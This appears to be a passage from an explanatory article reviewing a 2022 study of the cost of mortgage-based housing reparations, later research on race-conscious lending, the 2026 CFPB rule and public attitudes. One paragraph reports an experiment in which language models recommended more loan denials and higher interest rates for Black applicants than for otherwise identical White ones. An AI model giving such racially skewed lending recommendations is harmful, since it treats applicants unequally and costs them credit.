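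In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential application data that include credit scores. They found that minority applicants tend to have lower scores and to borrow more relative to their means. Automated underwriting systems, which recommend whether to approve a loan and do not consider race, were less likely to recommend approving these applicants. Differences in measured risk explained most of the racial gaps in denials. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing even from the confidential data explained at least part of it.

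These findings support the 2022 paper's general argument, since removing bias from lenders' decisions would leave most of the gap in denials. But they undermine the cost estimate, because credit scores are one of the main differences between the applicants, and the model doesn't include them.

Bhutta and colleagues do not show that discrimination has vanished. They noted that lenders may unfairly discourage people from applying, as ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported, and that overt discrimination could return if the government enforced fair-lending law less strictly. Their main results concern denials, whereas So and colleagues also count high interest rates as failures.

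Newer kinds of software could also bring back unequal treatment. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes an experiment by Donald Bowen and others, who gave language models real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. Grants would be a poor remedy because the disparity arises between applicants with the same finances.

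So and colleagues describe their estimate of $891 million as a minimum because it leaves out people who might apply if help were available. That group could be large, since many renters never apply for a mortgage they don't expect to get. The estimate also leaves out applicants whom lenders rejected but the model classified as approved. But it includes people who probably already had a prime loan. Because the errors run in both directions, the figure is better read as a rough guide to scale than as a minimum.

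### Compensation or the price of access

The paper calls its result the cost of housing reparations, but it calculates how much money it would take to get certain applicants past a lender's cutoff, not how much families lost to redlining. If lenders relaxed their cutoffs, the figure would fall even though those losses had not changed.

The money would also go to different people than compensation would. A Black family that saved a 20% down payment despite redlining would get nothing. A Black applicant whose parents immigrated in 1995 would count in full, because HMDA records include race but not ancestry. Buyers of expensive homes would get more, since cutting the loan-to-value ratio by five points costs $5,000 on a $100,000 home and $30,000 on a $600,000 one.

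Evanston's program is closer to compensation. It is mainly for people who lived in the city during the years of official discrimination and for their descendants, and it pays them whether or not they want a mortgage. But the maximum is the same $25,000 however much a family lost.

Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, notes that philosophers disagree about what reparations are. The economist William Darity says their main aim must be to eliminate the racial wealth gap. According to Acharya (2023), in *Community advocates celebrate direct cash payment reparations option*, Darity argued that Evanston lacks the means to do this and should press for a national program instead. By Darity's standard, the sums in the 2022 paper are far too small. The average down payment grant of $41,256 is about a quarter of the $161,000 gap between median White and Black wealth in 2019, and only about 21,600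 people would receive one.

A single payment might not close the racial wealth gap for long, which is the argument for paying for access to mortgages. Wonyoung So and colleagues cite Derenoncourt's finding that even large lump sums may fail, because wealth accumulates at different rates for Black and White Americans. They conclude that policy should give people a lasting way to build wealth, such as owning a home. By this reasoning, a grant that leads to a prime mortgage could be worth more than its face value. That depends on whether the new owners keep their homes and whether the homes gain value, which the model does not predict. *Race-neutral vs race-conscious* (So and D'Ignazio, 2023) addresses wealth more directly by comparing how far different lending programs would narrow the gap.

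## Later studies, legal limits and reception

### Race-conscious and race-neutral lending

So and D'Ignazio's 2023 study concerns Special Purpose Credit Programs (SPCPs), which offer better loan terms to a disadvantaged group. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, but it allows these programs. Members of the group can share a race, national origin or gender, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Using Special Purpose Credit Programs to Expand Equality*. *How People-Based Special Purpose Credit Programs Can Reduce the Racial Homeownership Gap* (2022) argues for programs that lend directly to members of the group. A race-neutral program might instead choose borrowers by income or neighborhood.

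So and D'Ignazio used a predictive model to compare hypothetical nationwide versions of existing types of program. They found that race-conscious programs for individual borrowers would be two to three times as effective as the other types at closing the racial gap in housing wealth.

Targeting alone could produce a difference of that size. Suppose a city has 10,000 Black and 50,000 White households, and a program helps 1,000 buyers, each of whom gains $50,000 in housing wealth.

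| | Race-conscious program | Race-neutral program |
|---|---|---|
| Black buyers | 1,000 | 500 |
| White buyers | 0 | 500 |
| Rise in average Black housing wealth | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Rise in average White housing wealth | $0 | $500 |
| Reduction in the gap | $5,000 | $2,000 |

The race-conscious program does 2.5 times as much to close the gap as the race-neutral one, but this advantage depends heavily on the share of the race-neutral program's buyers who are Black. The ratio would be 3 if that share were 44% and 2 if it were 58%.

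Both programs in the example create $50 million of housing wealth. The race-neutral one scores worse partly because gains to White buyers widen the gap, even if those buyers are poor. That is a sensible measure of reparation to Black Americans but a poor measure of help for people who can't afford a home. A ratio also doesn't show the absolute effect, since "twice as effective" could mean closing 2% of the gap instead of 1%.

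### So's later work and Washington's program

The SPCP study became the third paper in So's dissertation. In the first, a theoretical paper, So names three ways urban technology can continue old inequalities while appearing race-neutral: formalizing, context removal and legitimization, and penalization. The second examines the tenant screening services that landlords use to vet renters and how landlords act on the results.

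Mortgage pricing illustrates the last two. A lender's model includes the size of a down payment but not why it is small, and the borrower then pays a higher rate. Wonyoung So made this argument in a 2026 interview with Bryan Boyer, *Access to Housing and Technology that Repairs*, saying that people whom the system discriminated against "end up paying double". By then So had joined the University of Michigan as an assistant professor of urban technology, according to Taubman College's *So and Boyer discuss reparative technology for Urban Tech substack* (2026).

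In the interview, So said that reparative technology can work in two ways, by exposing how a technology adds to inequality or by changing an algorithm's outcomes. So called treating people explicitly differently "almost the only way to fix the underlying inequality". This sounds closer to the 2021 proposal for algorithmic reparation than to the 2022 paper, which used algorithms mainly for policy analysis. But So's example was larger down payment grants for people who had suffered discrimination, which a lender can accept without changing its model.

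So's main example of reparative technology was the Covenant Homeownership Program in Washington State. The state studied how racial covenants had been used to discriminate, and legislators then used the findings to justify a statewide down payment assistance program.

As So describes it, Washington's program relies on historical research and uses no algorithm. It still follows the 2022 paper's division of labor, in which researchers identify the harm and a government decides on the remedy. The paper's calculation for Evanston could also help Washington decide how much assistance a buyer needs.

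### The law as of December 2026

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, cited that case when it restricted SPCPs, according to Financial Services Perspectives (2026). Since July 21, 2026, for-profit lenders have been barred from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. Cullen and Dykman's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B* notes that the ban also covers programs in which a for-profit company merely participates. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. In June it also withdrew its 2020 guidance on setting up SPCPs, according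 to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule in October. Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

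Government programs must also satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Supreme Court still accepts race-based remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law, and a 2026 article in the *Washington University Law Review* argues that remedies tied to specific government acts can survive a constitutional challenge. By that reasoning, Evanston's program has a better chance than a national program for all Black borrowers, because it relies on evidence about the city's own zoning. The Justice Department has nevertheless asked a judge to halt Evanston's program. The 2022 paper's study of neighborhood grades would be weak evidence in such a case, because it uses the grades only as a proxy for wider attitudes.

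The CFPB rule bars for-profit lenders from offering the kind of program that So and D'Ignazio found most effective. Shelterforce, a housing magazine, reports that policymakers who want to advance racial equity are told to target income or place instead of race. If the 2023 estimate is right, following that advice would narrow the housing wealth gap only a third to a half as much as targeting race would.

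The same rule ended disparate-impact claims under the regulation. These claims had allowed applicants to challenge a neutral lending policy because of its unequal results. The accurate, race-blind model that So and colleagues criticized in 2022 is therefore harder to challenge under the Act, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the bureau's interpretation.

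The CFPB's main objection to race-conscious programs is that Congress passed the Act to prevent discrimination, so using race to decide who is eligible defeats its purpose. Kim defends race-aware algorithms in the *California Law Review*. Kim argues that calling them a departure from neutral treatment wrongly assumes that an algorithm was neutral before anyone considered race, when its designers had already made choices about what it should do.

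Kim's argument is strong when applied to designers' choices about what to predict or which data to use. It offers less support for race-based grants, because they treat applicants of different races differently even if the lender's model is sound. Supporters of such grants need the historical argument that the money repays a debt.

### Redress and just institutions

In *Redress and worldmaking*, Aurora Zhang distinguishes redress for the past from building just institutions. Computing damages falls under redress and means estimating what people would have had without the wrong, then paying them the difference. The 2022 paper's first study supplies part of such an estimate, but for neighborhoods rather than families.

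A damages payment does not change the lending system. An applicant who receives $45,000 can get a better mortgage, but if the family loses the house, the applicant's children will face the same lending rules. A dollar estimate also leaves out harms with no obvious price, such as exclusion from a neighborhood, and public acknowledgment of those harms, which So calls for in the conclusion of the dissertation. The grants in the 2022 paper's second study are hard to classify as either damages or lending reform, because they neither match what families lost nor change how lenders decide.

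Zhang and A.E. Hosoi, one of the 2022 paper's authors, later modeled changes to the institutions themselves. In the model of Zhang and Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, each person has a probability p of paying on time, and a lender approves everyone above a cutoff. An approved borrower who pays on time becomes more likely to do so again, by an amount k. One who pays late becomes less likely to, by c times k. Rejected people stay where they are. The expected change for an approved borrower is therefore

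kp − ck(1 − p)

If k is 0.05 and c is 2, a late payment does twice as much harm as a timely one does good. A borrower with a 90% chance of paying on time gains 3.5 percentage points on average, and one with a 70% chance gains half a point. A borrower with a 60% chance loses a point. If one group starts with more people near the top, it usually gains more from the same rule, and the gap between groups grows.

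Zhang and Hosoi's corollary that this happens at any cutoff is too strong. If everyone in the better-off group has a 60% chance of repaying and everyone in the other group has a 40% chance, a 50% cutoff narrows the gap, because the first group gets loans that harm it and the second gets none. They are more careful in the abstract, where they say that a cutoff cannot narrow the gap unless the lender departs from the policy that is best for both groups.

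They then compared three policies:

- changing only the cutoff
- making late payments less damaging for everyone
- making late payments less damaging for the disadvantaged group only

The second and third could involve a smaller drop in credit score after one late payment, or easier access to forbearance, which lets borrowers postpone payments during a crisis. Zhang and Hosoi assumed that the same resources reduce the damage twice as much if they go to one group instead of both.

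In simulations with invented populations, the best policy depended on the starting conditions and on how much the policymaker valued equality compared with total gains. Targeted help was often best when total gains mattered more, because the better-off group had less room to improve. When equality mattered most, the best policy tended to be changing the cutoff alone, which closes the gap by making the better-off group worse off. Zhang and Hosoi see this as a reason not to pursue equal outcomes for their own sake.

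They also applied the model to Black and White mortgage applicants in Massachusetts. They trained a logistic regression on the payment records of loans from early 2017, then used it to predict late payment among people who applied in 2021. Helping both groups worked best when late payments did more harm than timely ones did good and the policymaker could greatly reduce that harm. For smaller reductions the result is unclear, because the paper recommends changing only the cutoff but describes reducing the harm for one group.

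So and D'Ignazio measured success only by how far a program would close the racial gap, while Zhang and Hosoi also counted gains to White borrowers as a benefit. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict.

The Massachusetts results are better read as an illustration than as advice. The regression used only the loan amount, the number of units in the property and the two ratios. It predicted a single late payment rather than default, because the data contained too few defaults. Zhang and Hosoi also tried a range of values for c without estimating the real one, so readers can't tell from the data which of their recommendations applies. Still, Zhang and Hosoi examine what happens to borrowers after they get a loan, which the 2022 paper's cost estimate leaves out.

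### What the public thinks

Any program of this kind needs political support. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues surveyed 1,193 people in the United States for *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025). They cite the work on the cost of reparations and on lending programs as examples of affirmative algorithms, which prioritize historically marginalized groups, but their experiments concerned hiring (598 people) and bail (595), not housing.

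Each participant read about an algorithm that recommended whom to interview or release. In one version it favored historically marginalized people among similar candidates, in another it favored historically privileged people, and in a third it treated everyone equally. A control group learned nothing about whom the algorithm favored. Participants then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was and how much they trusted and supported it.

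In both experiments, participants rated equal treatment higher than either kind of favoritism. In hiring, they preferred the affirmative algorithm to the one that favored the privileged, but in bail decisions they rated the two about equally badly.

Participants who were more liberal trusted and supported the affirmative hiring algorithm more, and non-White participants rated the affirmative bail algorithm higher than White participants did. These differences were small. The type of algorithm accounted for 14 to 24% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, while its interaction with politics in hiring, or with race in bail decisions, accounted for only 2 to 3%.

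Lima and colleagues also told some participants that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to marginalized groups. This had no significant effect on how they rated the algorithms. The result is discouraging for researchers who hope evidence of past harm will win support for reparations. But participants read only two general paragraphs, which didn't name any group. A documented case against a particular city might persuade more people.

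The results also don't transfer easily to the 2022 paper, because people who dislike an algorithm that favors one defendant over another may accept one that estimates the cost of a grant. They might still object to the grant itself if only Black borrowers can get it.

### How much attention the paper received

Crossref, an index of scholarly publications, had recorded 27 citations of the 2022 paper by spring 2026. That is a modest number for nearly four years, although Crossref misses citations when publishers don't supply their reference lists.

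Lima and colleagues cite the paper only in passing, as an example, and a University of Michigan reading list includes it among works on race, technology and reparations. The 2023 study by So and D'Ignazio takes its approach furthest, using prediction to compare possible remedies. Zhang also engages with its ideas in two papers, examining the purpose of reparations in one and modeling changes that grants would not bring about in the other.

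Much of this closer engagement came from the same circle at MIT. D'Ignazio and So were extending their own work. Hosoi co-wrote the 2024 paper. Its acknowledgments include So and D'Ignazio, and it had funding from the MIT-IBM lab that paid for the 2022 research. These connections make the later studies weak evidence that the method has spread, though they don't make the results wrong.

Algorithmic reparation in general has a larger audience than the 2022 paper. *The Injustice of Fairness*, published by Davis and Williams in June 2026, extends their 2021 article into a 174-page book on why they think efforts to make algorithms fair keep failing. In an endorsement, the media scholar Wendy Chun praises its treatment of employment discrimination law and of the obstacles to algorithmic reparation. The book offers a general program for changing algorithms, while the 2022 paper offers estimates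 that other researchers could check with better data. Neither Zhang and Hosoi nor Lima and colleagues reran either of the paper's two studies.
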